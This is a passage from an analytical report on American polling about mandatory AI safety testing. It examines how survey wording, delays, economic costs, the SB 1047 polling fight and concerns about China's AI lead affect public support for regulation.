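Polls support the premise that most Americans think AI is developing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, in which 64% said AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Another 27% said the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A YouGov (2026) poll for The Economist around the start of June had similar results, with 65% saying too quickly, 22% about right and 1% too slowly. Fox News asked voters about the use of AI rather than its development, and six in ten said it was moving too quickly (Bevan, 2026, *To AI or Not To AI?*).

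People who say AI is developing "too fast" would not necessarily welcome a slowdown. Some may mean that AI is developing faster than the law, and they might be content with the present pace once testing was in place. Others may want AI to stop replacing truck drivers but to speed up cancer research. About half of the adults in the AP-NORC survey also called promoting innovation a highly important task for the government, so at least some people must think both that AI is developing too fast and that promoting innovation is important.

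A rough calculation shows how much the argument, if entirely right, would weaken Gallup's 80% result. It assumes that 64% of Gallup's respondents also thought AI was developing too fast, and that all of them chose rules. Of every 100 adults, that leaves 36 for whom a slowdown might be a real loss, of whom 16 would choose rules, 9 would choose speed and 11 would be unsure. Rules would still be the most common choice in this group, but with 44% support, well below 80%.

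This calculation assumes the worst case for supporters of regulation. If some people who thought AI was moving too fast still chose speed, or were unsure, more of the others must have chosen rules. The calculation also combines surveys taken more than a year apart, and the public may have been less bothered by the pace of AI in early 2025.

Gallup's own figures on trust, which come from a single survey, are more encouraging. Among people who chose rules, 30% trusted AI at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 56% of those who chose speed. So about 24 of every 100 adults trusted AI and chose rules, while only 5 trusted AI and chose speed. Since 31 in 100 trusted AI altogether, roughly three-quarters of them preferred rules. Trusting AI to be fair is not the same as wanting more of it soon, but people who trust it presumably have more to lose from a slowdown than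 people who don't. The argument that people lose nothing from slower development therefore seems right about a large part of the 80% who chose rules, but wrong about a substantial minority of them.

Some of the 80% may also have doubted that AI development would slow. Public First's *What does the public think about AI?* (2025), a research company's survey findings, describes Americans of both parties as "torn" on whether slowing AI development is possible.

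If most voters want AI to develop more slowly, their support for rules doesn't prove that they would make sacrifices. But the same preference weakens opponents' warning that testing will slow AI down, because these voters would welcome a slowdown.

### Slower chatbots or delayed medicines

Opponents argue more convincingly that people don't know what they would be giving up. Many respondents may think of a chatbot when a pollster says "AI", and they can easily wait six months for a slightly better one. They might answer differently if the delay affected a treatment for their mother's illness.

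Some evidence suggests that people know AI mainly as a tool for small tasks. In Fox's December poll, people who used AI at least a few times a month most often said they used it for research and learning (24%), asking questions (15%) and work (12%). More than a quarter of all voters never used it. Quinnipiac University (2025) found that April, as Gallup's survey was starting, that 51% of Americans felt they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about AI. Such people have to decide for themselves what a phrase like "developing AI capabilities more slowly" would involve.

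People also tend to think better of AI in medicine than elsewhere. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August survey of 1,128 adult citizens, 43% said AI had had a positive impact on healthcare and medicine and 23% a negative one, while only 24% saw a positive impact on American society in general. Public First lists faster science among the benefits people valued most, and CBS News describes Americans as optimistic about scientific advances from AI but worried about jobs. Opponents of testing could therefore appeal to what voters like best about AI by arguing that testing puts those advances at risk.

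Still, the reply shows only that support *could* fall. The Axios Harris question comes closest to testing this, since "breakthroughs" suggests cures more than chatbots, and 77% still chose to go slowly. Enthusiasm for medical AI is also limited. The 43% is short of a majority, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found Americans divided about AI's impact on health care. The public is also more used to waiting for tests in medicine than in any other field, and few people want to abolish drug trials.

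A fair survey question would describe the length of the delay accurately. If researchers needed a new model to find a drug, a 30-day review of the model would make them start a month later, not years later, and the drug would still have to go through its own trials. Asking whether people support testing "even if it delays cures for cancer" would exaggerate the harm from a short review, and "even if it means developing AI more slowly" may understate the harm from a long one just as badly.

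### The missing comparison

No pollster appears to have published a split-sample experiment that tells only some respondents that an AI testing mandate would cause delays, so nobody can say how many points of support a delay removes.

The closest evidence on how slower development affects support is a set of eight questions in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute presents them as eight framings of federal oversight and reports support from 59% to 78%. That range doesn't measure the effect of wording, because the questions describe different policies, from a testing program run by government experts to mandatory safety standards, and the same 1,007 people answered all of them. The 59% is for a question in which critics warn of slower AI development, among other things, but the 19-point range can't be attributed to that warning because the policy changes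 too.

Gallup found 80% support for AI rules even if they slow development, 9 points below the 89% support Verasight found for independent review. This difference doesn't show how slower development affects support, because the polls asked about different policies and the difference disappears when Gallup's unsure respondents are excluded.

The experiment would be fairly easy to run. One group would be asked only whether they support requiring independent tests before release. A second would also be told that the tests delay new models by 30 days, a third that they delay them by six months, and a fourth that the six-month delay also applies to AI systems used in medical research. If support in the first group were 80%, the experiment would need about 1,100 people per group, or 4,400 in all, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 5-point fall. That is more people than an ordinary poll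 surveys but less than a third of Lundgren and Tallberg's sample.

Slower development might not reduce support. Some people probably oppose testing mandates because they expect the tests to be a formality, and a six-month delay might convince them that the law was serious.

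## Higher costs for companies, workers and consumers

Pollsters have seldom asked whether people would still support mandatory AI safety testing if it raised prices or cost jobs. These costs are a harder test of support than delay, because many Americans would welcome slower AI development but few would welcome higher prices or losing a job. Gallup asked about speed, and Swartz reports a question about China. Most of the evidence on economic costs comes from a 2024 fight in California over a bill that opponents said would drive companies and jobs out of the state.

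### Who would pay

Testing takes staff, computing time, auditors and lawyers. A poll question can put the expense on any of four groups:

- *Companies* pay for tests and paperwork, and pay fines if they break the rules.
- *Workers in a region* lose jobs and investment if AI companies shrink or move away.
- *Users* pay higher prices.
- *Taxpayers* pay for the officials who check the results.

Some of the costs to companies, workers and consumers are the same money counted at different points. A company that spends $20 million on tests can take a smaller profit, hire fewer people or raise its prices, though raising prices is hard if competitors don't raise theirs. If a survey question mentions only higher costs for companies, people have to work out whether any of that cost would reach them, and most probably won't try.

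Support should hold up best when a large company pays, because most people would not bear the cost themselves and many distrust the company. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) found that 66% of likely voters distrusted AI companies to focus adequately on safety, while 25% trusted them. Some of the 66% may see a fine as a benefit. Fines also differ from other costs because a company can avoid them by obeying the law. People may feel differently about costs to a startup with ten employees, which is presumably why opponents of regulation talk about startups so much.

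Job losses hurt a few people badly, and who they are depends on where they live, since a job that leaves California may move to Texas. A price rise affects only people who pay for AI, while a tax affects everybody, including people who wish AI didn't exist. If people considered only their self-interest, a tax should reduce support for a mandate more than a fine on a large company would.

The cost per person may be tiny. As a hypothetical example, if testing a model cost $20 million and the model had 20 million paying subscribers, the cost would be $1 per subscriber. A federal testing office with an annual budget of $100 million would cost each American adult about 40 cents a year. When a pollster asks about "higher prices" without giving a figure, one respondent may imagine an extra $1 and another an extra $100.

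### The California bill

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote the bill, SB 1047. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) lists the duties the bill would have put on developers. Before using or releasing a model, they would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure, and add safeguards. They would also have had to publish a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year and keep the ability to shut the model down. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to adapt by further training. Developers would have designed their own tests, so the testing mandate was fairly mild.

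The bill passed the state Senate 32 to 1 in May and the Assembly 48 to 16 in August, according to the California Chamber of Commerce's record of votes (CalChamber, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

The Chamber, a business group, had opposed the bill on economic grounds. CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024) publicized an analysis by the firm Encina Advisors, which predicted that substantial parts of California's AI industries would shut down or leave. The bill was vetoed, so this prediction was never tested. The bill would have applied to anyone doing business in California, however, so a company couldn't have escaped it just by moving its offices to another state. The journalist Garrison Lovely reported in The American Prospect that several researchers at leading AI companies dismissed the idea of an exodus, and one called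 it "complete nonsense".

### One bill in five wordings

Both sides cited polls. In May 2024, David Binder Research interviewed 800 likely California voters for the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill (in California, an outside group that formally backs a bill). Another co-sponsor commissioned YouGov to survey 1,136 registered voters nationwide in September. Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) lists the questions, and the group's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) announced the result.

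The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, ran several polls. *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) lists the questions the institute asked 1,000 Californians on July 9. In September, its director, Daniel Colson, wrote new questions with Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center who was skeptical of regulating AI. The institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports how 1,018 likely California voters answered them.

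Opponents cited a poll by the firm Bold Decision, which questioned 1,005 likely voters from August 9 to 12. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) found more opposition than support.

| Poll | What people read about testing and dangers | What they read about costs | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | Companies must "test for safety risks"; biological weapons, power failures | Nothing | 77% | Not published |
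| AI Policy Institute, *SB 1047 Survey*, July | Companies must "conduct safety tests"; cyberattacks, biological weapons | "Red tape", departing companies, harm to small developers | 59% | 20% |
| Bold Decision, Rosenblatt, August | Nothing | Fines on small startups, "state bureaucrats", lost jobs and investment | 28% | 46% |
| AI Policy Institute with Ball, September | Safety protocols and audits; cyberattacks, biological weapons | Concentrated power, harm to open-source AI | 62% | 25% |
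| YouGov for Economic Security Project Action, September | Almost the same text as David Binder Research | Nothing | 78% | 12% |

The institute also polled in between. AI Policy Institute's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* reports 65% for and 25% against in early August, and Lovely mentions 70% support later that month. Overall support rose from July to early August as the share with no opinion fell from 22% to about 10%, but among people who took a side, it fell from 75% to 72%. That figure was 71% on the question that Ball helped to write, so involving a critic hardly changed the result, although Colson was involved in both.

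Three California universities, which were on neither side of the debate over the bill, surveyed 1,685 likely voters in September 2024. USC's *Katie Porter early frontrunner for California governor* (2024) reports that 56.9% supported the bill and 14.7% opposed it. More than a quarter had no opinion, and 79% of the rest were in favor. USC paraphrases the question, describing a bill that would make developers of advanced models "adopt safety measures". This is good evidence that the bill's popularity wasn't just a product of its sponsors' wording.

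The sponsors chose a favorable figure for their headline. The "80%" is the share of YouGov's respondents who wanted Newsom to sign the bill, and the published answers to that question didn't include "not sure." When the AI Policy Institute asked Californians the same thing in July and offered "not sure" as an answer, 52% said he should sign, 14% wanted a veto and 34% didn't know. Excluding the undecided, 79% said he should sign.

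### The Bold Decision question

Bold Decision began its question by telling people that SB 1047 would set up a state agency to "determine how AI models can be developed", and that small startups could have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for not carrying out the orders of state bureaucrats. It stated both points as fact but presented the loss of jobs as an opposing argument, writing that "some say" such rules would make companies leave, "taking investment and jobs away from California". It then asked whether people supported a proposal like this, "given everything you just read".

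The previous question primed respondents for this one. It cited experts who thought AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years, a very high forecast for a state with roughly 18 million payroll jobs. After reading this, 80% said it was very or somewhat important for California to lead the AI industry. They then read that a bill might send the jobs elsewhere.

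Rosenblatt's summary reports "great concern" among voters that the bill would hurt innovation, jobs and the state's economy. In the five published questions, the pollster never asked voters whether they had these concerns, but presented the concerns to them. After reading them, 46% of respondents opposed the bill.

The California Chamber of Commerce almost certainly paid for the August survey, although the memo, addressed to "Interested Parties", doesn't name a client. According to Lovely, the Chamber got the result into Politico's California newsletter just before the final votes, without at first publishing the full results. When Lovely asked about the wording, Rosenblatt didn't comment, but Denise Davis replied for the Chamber and defended it. The Chamber also used the same firm three months later, since CalChamber's *The People's Voice* (2025) lists Bold Decision as one of two pollsters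 behind its own November survey. The American Prospect calls the August survey the Chamber's poll but doesn't say outright who paid.

### Why 62% and 28% can't be subtracted

Support was 34 points lower in the Bold Decision poll than in the poll that Colson and Ball wrote together. The two polls differ in almost every respect, including their wording, so the gap doesn't measure how much hearing about fines and lost jobs reduces support for the bill.

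The most important difference is that Bold Decision's question doesn't mention safety tests, audits or precautions, or any danger that might call for them. Respondents would learn that officials want to control AI companies and fine small ones, but not why. The Colson and Ball question doesn't use the word "testing" either, but it lists "safety protocols, conducting audits, and certifying compliance" and includes supporters' warning about cyberattacks and biological weapons. A mandate presented without its purpose looks like a different policy to respondents, and it would probably lose support even if it cost nothing.

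A pollster would need four versions of the question to separate the effect of omitting the purpose from the effect of mentioning the cost. Two of the figures below come from the real polls, treated here as if they were versions of one question, and two are invented.

| | No money mentioned | Fines and lost jobs mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Precautions and dangers described | 62% (real) | 52% (invented) |
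| Precautions and dangers left out | 38% (invented) | 28% (real) |

With these figures, mentioning money lowers support by 10 points and leaving out the purpose lowers it by 24. Swapping the two invented figures would reverse the sizes of these effects. The real polls fit both cases equally well, and they also fit many others.

Other differences between the polls also widen the gap. Bold Decision used the words "burdensome" and "bureaucrats", put a forecast of 11 million jobs just before the question, and gave the critics' argument but no supporter's argument. It also offered "neutral" as an answer, which 26% chose, but this explains little of the gap. Among people who took a side, support was 38% in one poll and 71% in the other, still a difference of 33 points.

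The 62% who supported the bill had also heard about some drawbacks. Colson and Ball told people that, according to opponents, the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry and harm open-source AI, meaning models whose inner workings anyone may download and change. Those drawbacks are real, but they don't include higher prices or lost jobs.

The institute's July question is more useful for judging the economic objections because it presented them alongside a description of the policy. Respondents read about safety tests, liability and biological weapons, as well as opponents' warnings about red tape, companies leaving California and small developers suffering most. Supporters still outnumbered opponents, 59% to 20%. So the threat of companies leaving isn't enough to turn most people against a testing bill when they also know what the bill is for. However, respondents may not have believed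 that threat, and the question didn't give the size of any fine.

### What each side said about the other's wording

Wiener called the Bold Decision item "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen". (A push poll spreads a message disguised as a question.) He said it described a bill that nobody was writing. Teri Olle, whose group co-sponsored the bill, told Lovely that the poll was "questionable at best and devious at worst", and pointed out that the Chamber couldn't get a majority against the bill even with such a question. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill called the question "really badly biased". Astral Codex Ten's pro-bill blog post *SB 1047 our side of the story* parodies the question as asking about a "HORRIBLE BILL".

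Davis said on the Chamber's behalf that the question came directly from the bill's language, including its financial penalties. That defense is partly right. In early August the bill still would have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, which later amendments replaced with a nine-member board. The bill was also harsher on companies then than when it passed. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) notes that before the last amendments the state could sue over negligent safety practices even if no harm had occurred or was imminent.

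As Brookings points out, the bill applied only to developers who spent enormous sums on computing, and it exempted small startups. A company with ten employees and no $100 million model would have owed nothing. It might have suffered indirectly if larger developers had stopped releasing models for it to build on, as the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned, but it would not have been fined. Bold Decision attributed a cost that falls on large, distrusted companies to small startups, the kind of company voters are most likely to feel sorry for.

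Bold Decision also helped the case against the bill by opening with the new agency and describing the bill mainly in terms of it. When the AI Policy Institute asked about eight provisions separately in July, this agency, the Frontier Model Division, had the least support, with 53% in favor, 13% against and 34% unsure. A requirement for cybersecurity protections, testing and risk management had 73% support.

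The supporters' polls had drawn complaints too, and the institute presented its collaboration with Ball as a response to criticism of earlier research. David Binder Research didn't mention a single drawback, which a critic could easily object to. It then told people more about the bill's provisions and reported that support had risen from 77% to 82%, which is not surprising, since they had heard only more of the supporters' case. The institute's July question did include opposing arguments, but one of them was that supporters were "fear mongering". That is more an insult than an argument, and a figure for compliance costs could have taken its place. The strategist who attacked the Chamber's wording granted that the institute's choice of arguments was debatable, but thought its question "much fairer".

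### From 62% to 48%

Later in the joint poll, the share siding with the bill's supporters fell to 48%, the institute reports, while 33% agreed more with its opponents and 19% were unsure. By then, the argument against the bill included economic costs, with critics warning of "burdensome regulations" that would hit startups and smaller companies hardest and hold back California's tech sector.

The 14-point drop is not an erosion of support for the bill, though it looks more like one than the gap between two separate polls does, because the same people answered both questions on the same day. They first said whether they supported the bill, then said which side they agreed with more. A voter can think the critics are right about startups and still want the bill because she worries more about biological weapons.

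The later item also listed supporters and opponents. The supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the *Los Angeles Times* and a large union. Nancy Pelosi, the mayor of San Francisco, and many startups and investors were listed as opponents. A Democrat who trusts Pelosi and dislikes Musk could switch sides for reasons unrelated to compliance costs.

A third item omitted this list of names and the burden on startups. In it, opponents warned of concentrated power and argued that lawmakers should deal with present harms first and let the national government handle long-term risks. 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. This suggests that changing the question from "support or oppose" to "agree more" accounts for some of the drop from 62%. The remaining 6 points, from 54% to 48%, could come from the burden on startups, the endorsers,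 or both. Colson and Ball could have separated these effects by showing the names to a random half of their sample.

### Californians and their own jobs

Californians stood to lose the most if AI companies left the state, but they supported the bill about as much as voters nationwide, many of whom lived in states that might have gained the jobs. In two polls that described the bill in nearly the same way and stated no cost, support was 77% in California (David Binder Research) and 78% nationally (YouGov). This is only a rough test of whether the possible losses affected support, and neither question mentioned jobs, so Californians may not have thought of them.

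The AI Policy Institute asked two questions that set regulation against its effect on the industry. In July, 57% thought that California should lead on regulating AI, 16% thought that it should avoid harsh rules that could push companies out, and the rest were unsure. "Lead" is an attractive word. In a Bold Decision poll, 80% wanted California to lead the industry itself, and some voters would no doubt like the state to lead in both. In early August, 55% thought the bill was good policy as it stood, while 23% wanted it to be less strict because it might discourage innovation.

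AI Policy Institute's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reports that tech workers, who had the most direct stake, supported the bill by 64% to 17% in July, after reading the same warnings about red tape and departing companies as everyone else. The institute doesn't say how many tech workers it surveyed, but the number can't be large in a sample of 1,000, so their apparent 5-point lead over other voters means little. Still, the result suggests that most tech workers either doubted the bill would put their jobs at risk, as opponents supposed, or wanted it anyway.

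### Prices, taxes and willingness to pay

Higher prices and taxes are the least studied costs. Pollsters don't seem to have published any question from 2025 or 2026 on whether Americans would accept a higher subscription price, a higher tax or any specific sum in exchange for AI safety testing. Even in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, respondents chose between policies with no prices attached: 78% chose mandatory standards, which were presented with a counterargument, and 8% chose no regulation.

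The closest evidence is Usercentrics' *Over half of consumers will pay more for brands that are transparent* (2026), which reports that 52% of consumers in several countries would pay more, by 7% on average, for brands that are open about how they use AI with personal data. Usercentrics sells privacy software, so it has a commercial interest in this finding, and openness about data is different from testing AI for dangerous capabilities. Shoppers who say they would pay more can also still buy the cheaper product.

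Polling on climate policy shows how people respond to a stated cost. EPIC (2025), the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, worked with AP-NORC to ask Americans whether they would pay a monthly carbon fee. Just 38% would pay $1, about three in ten would pay $10 or $20, and about two in ten would pay $75 or $100. Raising the fee from $1 to $100 reduced support by only about 18 points, whereas 62% would not pay even $1. Most of the people who refused seem to have objected to the fee itself, not its size. If AI testing worked the same way, accurately telling people that it would cost them $1 might remove a lot of support. But the comparison may not hold, because climate fees have been a partisan issue for decades, while fees for AI tests are too new for people to have formed a habit of opposing them.

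The same figures show why it matters how researchers summarize willingness to pay. Suppose that a fifth of people would pay $100 a month, another tenth would pay $20, another 8% would pay $1, and everybody else would pay nothing. The average is then

0.20 × $100 + 0.10 × $20 + 0.08 × $1 ≈ $22

Yet the median person would pay nothing. An economist weighing costs against benefits might use the $22, but a politician would look at the median, because a fee that 62% of people refuse loses a vote however strongly the other 38% support it.

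Some economists calculate what people should be willing to pay instead of asking them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a planner acting for a typical person, who could become very prosperous from advanced AI but faces a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The planner would give up 70% or more of consumption every year to remove that risk. This figure is based on extra consumption losing its value fairly slowly. If it loses value faster, the planner would give up almost everything or not build the technology at all. The calculation is also for removing the whole risk, which no testing law can guarantee. Its result is so far from a dollar a month that it shouldn't be used to predict a poll.

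A conjoint experiment could produce a real estimate. None of the three features that Lundgren and Tallberg varied in their regulatory proposals was a cost, but researchers could add a monthly price. The average willingness to pay for independent testing would then be

effect of adding the tests ÷ effect of adding $1 to the price

If including the tests raised a package's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, and each extra dollar a month lowered it by 2, people would on average be willing to pay $6 a month for the tests. This assumes that every extra dollar matters equally. The carbon figures give some reason to doubt that, so the prices in the packages should include zero and very small amounts.

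Such an experiment should also vary who pays. Half the respondents might read that the $6 is part of an AI subscription, and the other half that it is a tax. Many people use chatbots for free, so a 10% price rise would cost them nothing.

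## Losing ground to China

Politicians of both parties treat losing the lead over China as a serious downside of regulating AI, even though the loss, unlike a tax or a price rise, wouldn't take a definite sum from anybody. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples from a May 2025 Senate hearing. The Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said that "we want to win against China". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

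An opponent of testing mandates needs three claims to turn this into an argument:

1. The United States should lead the world in AI.
2. Safety rules would cost it the lead.
3. Keeping the lead is worth giving up the rules.

People who tell a pollster that American leadership in AI matters may still support mandatory testing. Some may think a month of testing is too short to affect the race, while others may expect the tests to make America lose its lead but want them anyway.

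### How much Americans value leading

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but fewer than half consider this at least very important. In a late June survey of 3,488 adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all.

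RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) sounds more emphatic than Pew's survey, but their results are similar. In the spring of 2025, RAND asked 2,000 adults to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10. It found that 37% chose 10 and 72% chose 6 or more, which it read as "a resounding yes" to the question of whether the public sees AI as a contest the country must win. About 44% chose 9 or 10, almost the same share as Pew's "extremely or very important", and many of those who chose 6, 7 or 8 would probably have told Pew "somewhat".

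RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China led the world in AI. Again 72% chose 6 or more, and 38% chose 10. People who were more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that the worry comes from the general rivalry between the two countries rather than from fears about AI in particular. If so, people might worry just as much about a Chinese lead in another industry, such as shipbuilding.

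Competition with China ranks fairly low when pollsters list it beside other goals. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten adults in the September 2026 AP-NORC survey said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a similar order in a survey for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers who want limits on how AI companies use their work. Unlike AP-NORC, the coalition has an interest in the result.

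These rankings don't show what people would sacrifice, because respondents could call every goal very important. Many people value both safety and leadership. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that, on another question in the RAND survey, 78% of adults gave an importance rating of 6 or more out of 10 to having a responsible body monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. Since 72% rated American leadership that highly, at least 72 + 78 − 100 = 50% must have given both goals such a rating.

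### Whether rules would cost the lead

None of these surveys asked whether safety rules would slow American companies more than Chinese ones. Pollsters usually build that assumption into the question, so nobody knows how many people share it.

Many Americans don't think the United States leads China in AI, although Trump has said "We're leading by a lot". In the June survey by Pew Research Center, 12% said the United States was more advanced than China in developing AI, 36% said China was ahead, 18% said the two were about equal, and 33% weren't sure.

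The impression that China is strong in AI also predates ChatGPT. The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 for what became GovAI, a research group on AI governance. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that 46% rated American AI research as above average or the best in the world, and 52% said the same of Chinese research. Different respondents rated each country, so nobody had to compare the two.

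A question about "losing the lead" means different things to respondents depending on which country they think is ahead. Someone who believes China is already ahead might disregard the warning, or might want fewer rules so that America can catch up.

The effect of testing on the actual race depends on both countries:

new lead = old lead − delay to American companies + delay to Chinese companies

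If America is six months ahead and testing delays its companies by one month while Chinese companies carry on as before, the lead shrinks to five months. The loss is smaller if an American company can work on its next model during testing, and larger if a model fails and the company needs half a year to fix it.

Chinese AI companies are regulated too. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that China began regulating AI seriously in 2021, starting with recommendation algorithms and then deepfakes, and added rules for generative AI in 2023. Carnegie argues that competition and regulation are compatible, not that regulation helped China catch up. But the 2023 rules were mainly meant to stop models from producing content that violates China's information controls, and a company can check for that without testing whether its model could help someone build a weapon. China's experience therefore shows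 that a country can regulate AI and remain competitive, but it doesn't show how much a testing mandate would cost.

### Choosing between rules and the race

When pollsters ask people to choose between regulating AI and staying ahead of China, more people usually choose regulation. Swartz reports that a majority of voters in Change Research's April 2026 survey preferred stricter regulation even if it meant potentially ceding the lead in AI to China. Other pollsters have worded the two options differently.

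| Poll | Rules | Competition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, March 2025 | "Strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation" | Fewer rules, to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if that increases risk | 62% to 20% |
| Searchlight Institute | Regulated research, even if it is slower than in other countries | No regulation, in order to compete | 67% to 15% |
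| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Use America's advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through "safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements" | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China | 50% to 23% |

The earlier Change Research survey, *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, also measured how much voters valued America's lead over China. It found that 65% thought trying to preserve the lead was a worthwhile goal, but only 20% chose fewer rules. So at least 45% of voters valued the lead but did not choose fewer rules to help keep it. And since 62% chose strict rules, at least 27% of voters (62 + 65 − 100) both valued the lead and chose strict rules. The real share is probably higher, because 27% is the lowest possible figure.

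These voters were willing to risk something they cared about, unlike people who support slower development because they think AI is moving too fast. But the quoted option for strict rules mentions slower innovation and doesn't mention China winning. Swartz describes the same survey as showing support for stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive globally. Voters who chose strict rules could have expected American companies to stay ahead while innovating a bit more slowly.

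Searchlight's question has a different weakness. The option favoring competitiveness was no regulation at all, which is more than most opponents of testing mandates ask for, so respondents who wanted light rules and a fast industry had no option that matched their view. The question also referred to "other countries" rather than China, and falling behind France is less alarming than falling behind China. The Logit Group, a research company, similarly reports that 78% of Americans favored stronger oversight even at the expense of "innovation or global competitiveness", but a respondent could support that while thinking only of innovation.

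Politico's *Poll* (2026) describes a more balanced choice between safe, well-regulated AI "even if that means China develops faster" and developing AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Among Trump voters who don't identify with his MAGA movement, 54% chose safety, even though they are among the voters most likely to sympathize with the White House.

The AI Policy Institute's June 2024 question is the only one in the table that mentions testing, going by the wording in TIME. Support for rules was also lowest on this question, at 50%. But supporting that option meant supporting much more than a domestic testing mandate, because America would use its advantage to hold back every other country. People may have rejected it because it sounded unrealistic or aggressive, and 27% chose neither side.

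Another poll from that summer found similar support. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (2024) reports that 48% of both Trump and Biden voters favored protecting Americans from AI harms over beating China. In Fox's December 2025 poll, a much larger share, 80%, chose careful development over a lead on China. Opinion may have changed in the 17 months between the polls, but the two results can't establish that it did, because the Fox question was worded differently and almost nobody was undecided on it.

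In January 2025 the institute polled 1,228 people about regulation without mentioning a race with China. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 73% favored mandatory safety measures and approval by a government board before release, 7% preferred no regulation, and 20% were unsure. The institute finished interviewing on January 21, about a week before the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot topped American app stores. Many people first heard of a serious Chinese competitor that month, so the poll couldn't measure how they reacted to one. Change Research polled two months later and still found that 62% favored strict rules.

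### When a warning about China changed the answer

One poll recorded a large loss of support after people considered China. It appears in *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024), from America's New Majority Project, a group associated with Newt Gingrich, the former Republican Speaker of the House. The Republican polling firm McLaughlin & Associates, working with the company Gingrich360, surveyed 2,000 registered voters online from May 11 to 14, 2024.

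The pollsters first asked whether people preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies "that put limits on its development". They then asked two questions about China. In one, they warned that "China and the Chinese Communist Party" might take the lead if America slowed its AI development, and asked whether a Chinese lead or rapid development at home was the greater risk to Americans' safety. Forty-three percent said a Chinese lead, 36% said rapid development and 22% didn't know. In the other, they asked how much people trusted the Chinese Communist Party to keep to an international agreement limiting AI. They then repeated the opening question.

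| | Before the China questions | After them | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| As quickly as possible | 19% | 33% | +14 |
| Limits on development | 66% | 50% | −16 |
| Don't know | 15% | 17% | +2 |

At least 16% of Americans must have changed their answer, because support for limits fell by 16 points, though the project describes this as 14% changing their opinion. The lead of limits over speed fell from 47 points to 17. Among people who took a side, support for limits fell from 78% to 60%, so the drop isn't only due to people becoming unsure.

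Respondents answered the same question before and after the warning, and there was no control group, so asking twice may have exaggerated the change or hidden part of it. The experiments by Jordan and colleagues would suggest that it hid part of the change, in which case the warning was more persuasive than the figures show.

The warning was also one-sided. Between the two times they were asked, voters read nothing about what limits might prevent, such as a terrorist using a model to plan an attack. They also had to consider whether the Chinese Communist Party would keep its promises, which probably made an agreement with China seem hopeless. A voter who opposed both letting China lead and signing a treaty would have struggled to see a safe way to limit AI.

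McLaughlin & Associates could have solved the design problem without interviewing more voters. If a random half of the 2,000 voters had answered the China questions first and the other half had answered the policy question first, the firm could have measured a 16-point fall with a margin of error of about 4 points.

The poll is still evidence that competition with China affects public support. The change was large, in the direction opponents predict, and hard to explain as only a side effect of repetition. But the question was about "limits on development", which could mean anything from a brief safety test to a cap on how powerful models may become. A warning about China might reduce support for a cap much more than support for a test.

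America's New Majority Project concludes that the threat of a Chinese lead "can soften support for restrictions" but that rapid development "is still a minority position", and the figures fit both claims.

### The 2018 experiment

Zhang and Dafoe's survey included the kind of random assignment that this poll lacks. All 2,000 respondents first read that, according to leading analysts, the United States and China were starting an AI arms race and investing billions of dollars in surveillance, autonomous weapons and other systems. A control group read nothing more. Each of three other groups also read a short news article:

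- The *nationalist* article said that America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
- The *arms race* article said that the race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The *common humanity* article gave the same warning, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

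All respondents then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that worsened the arms race. The other was that America should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

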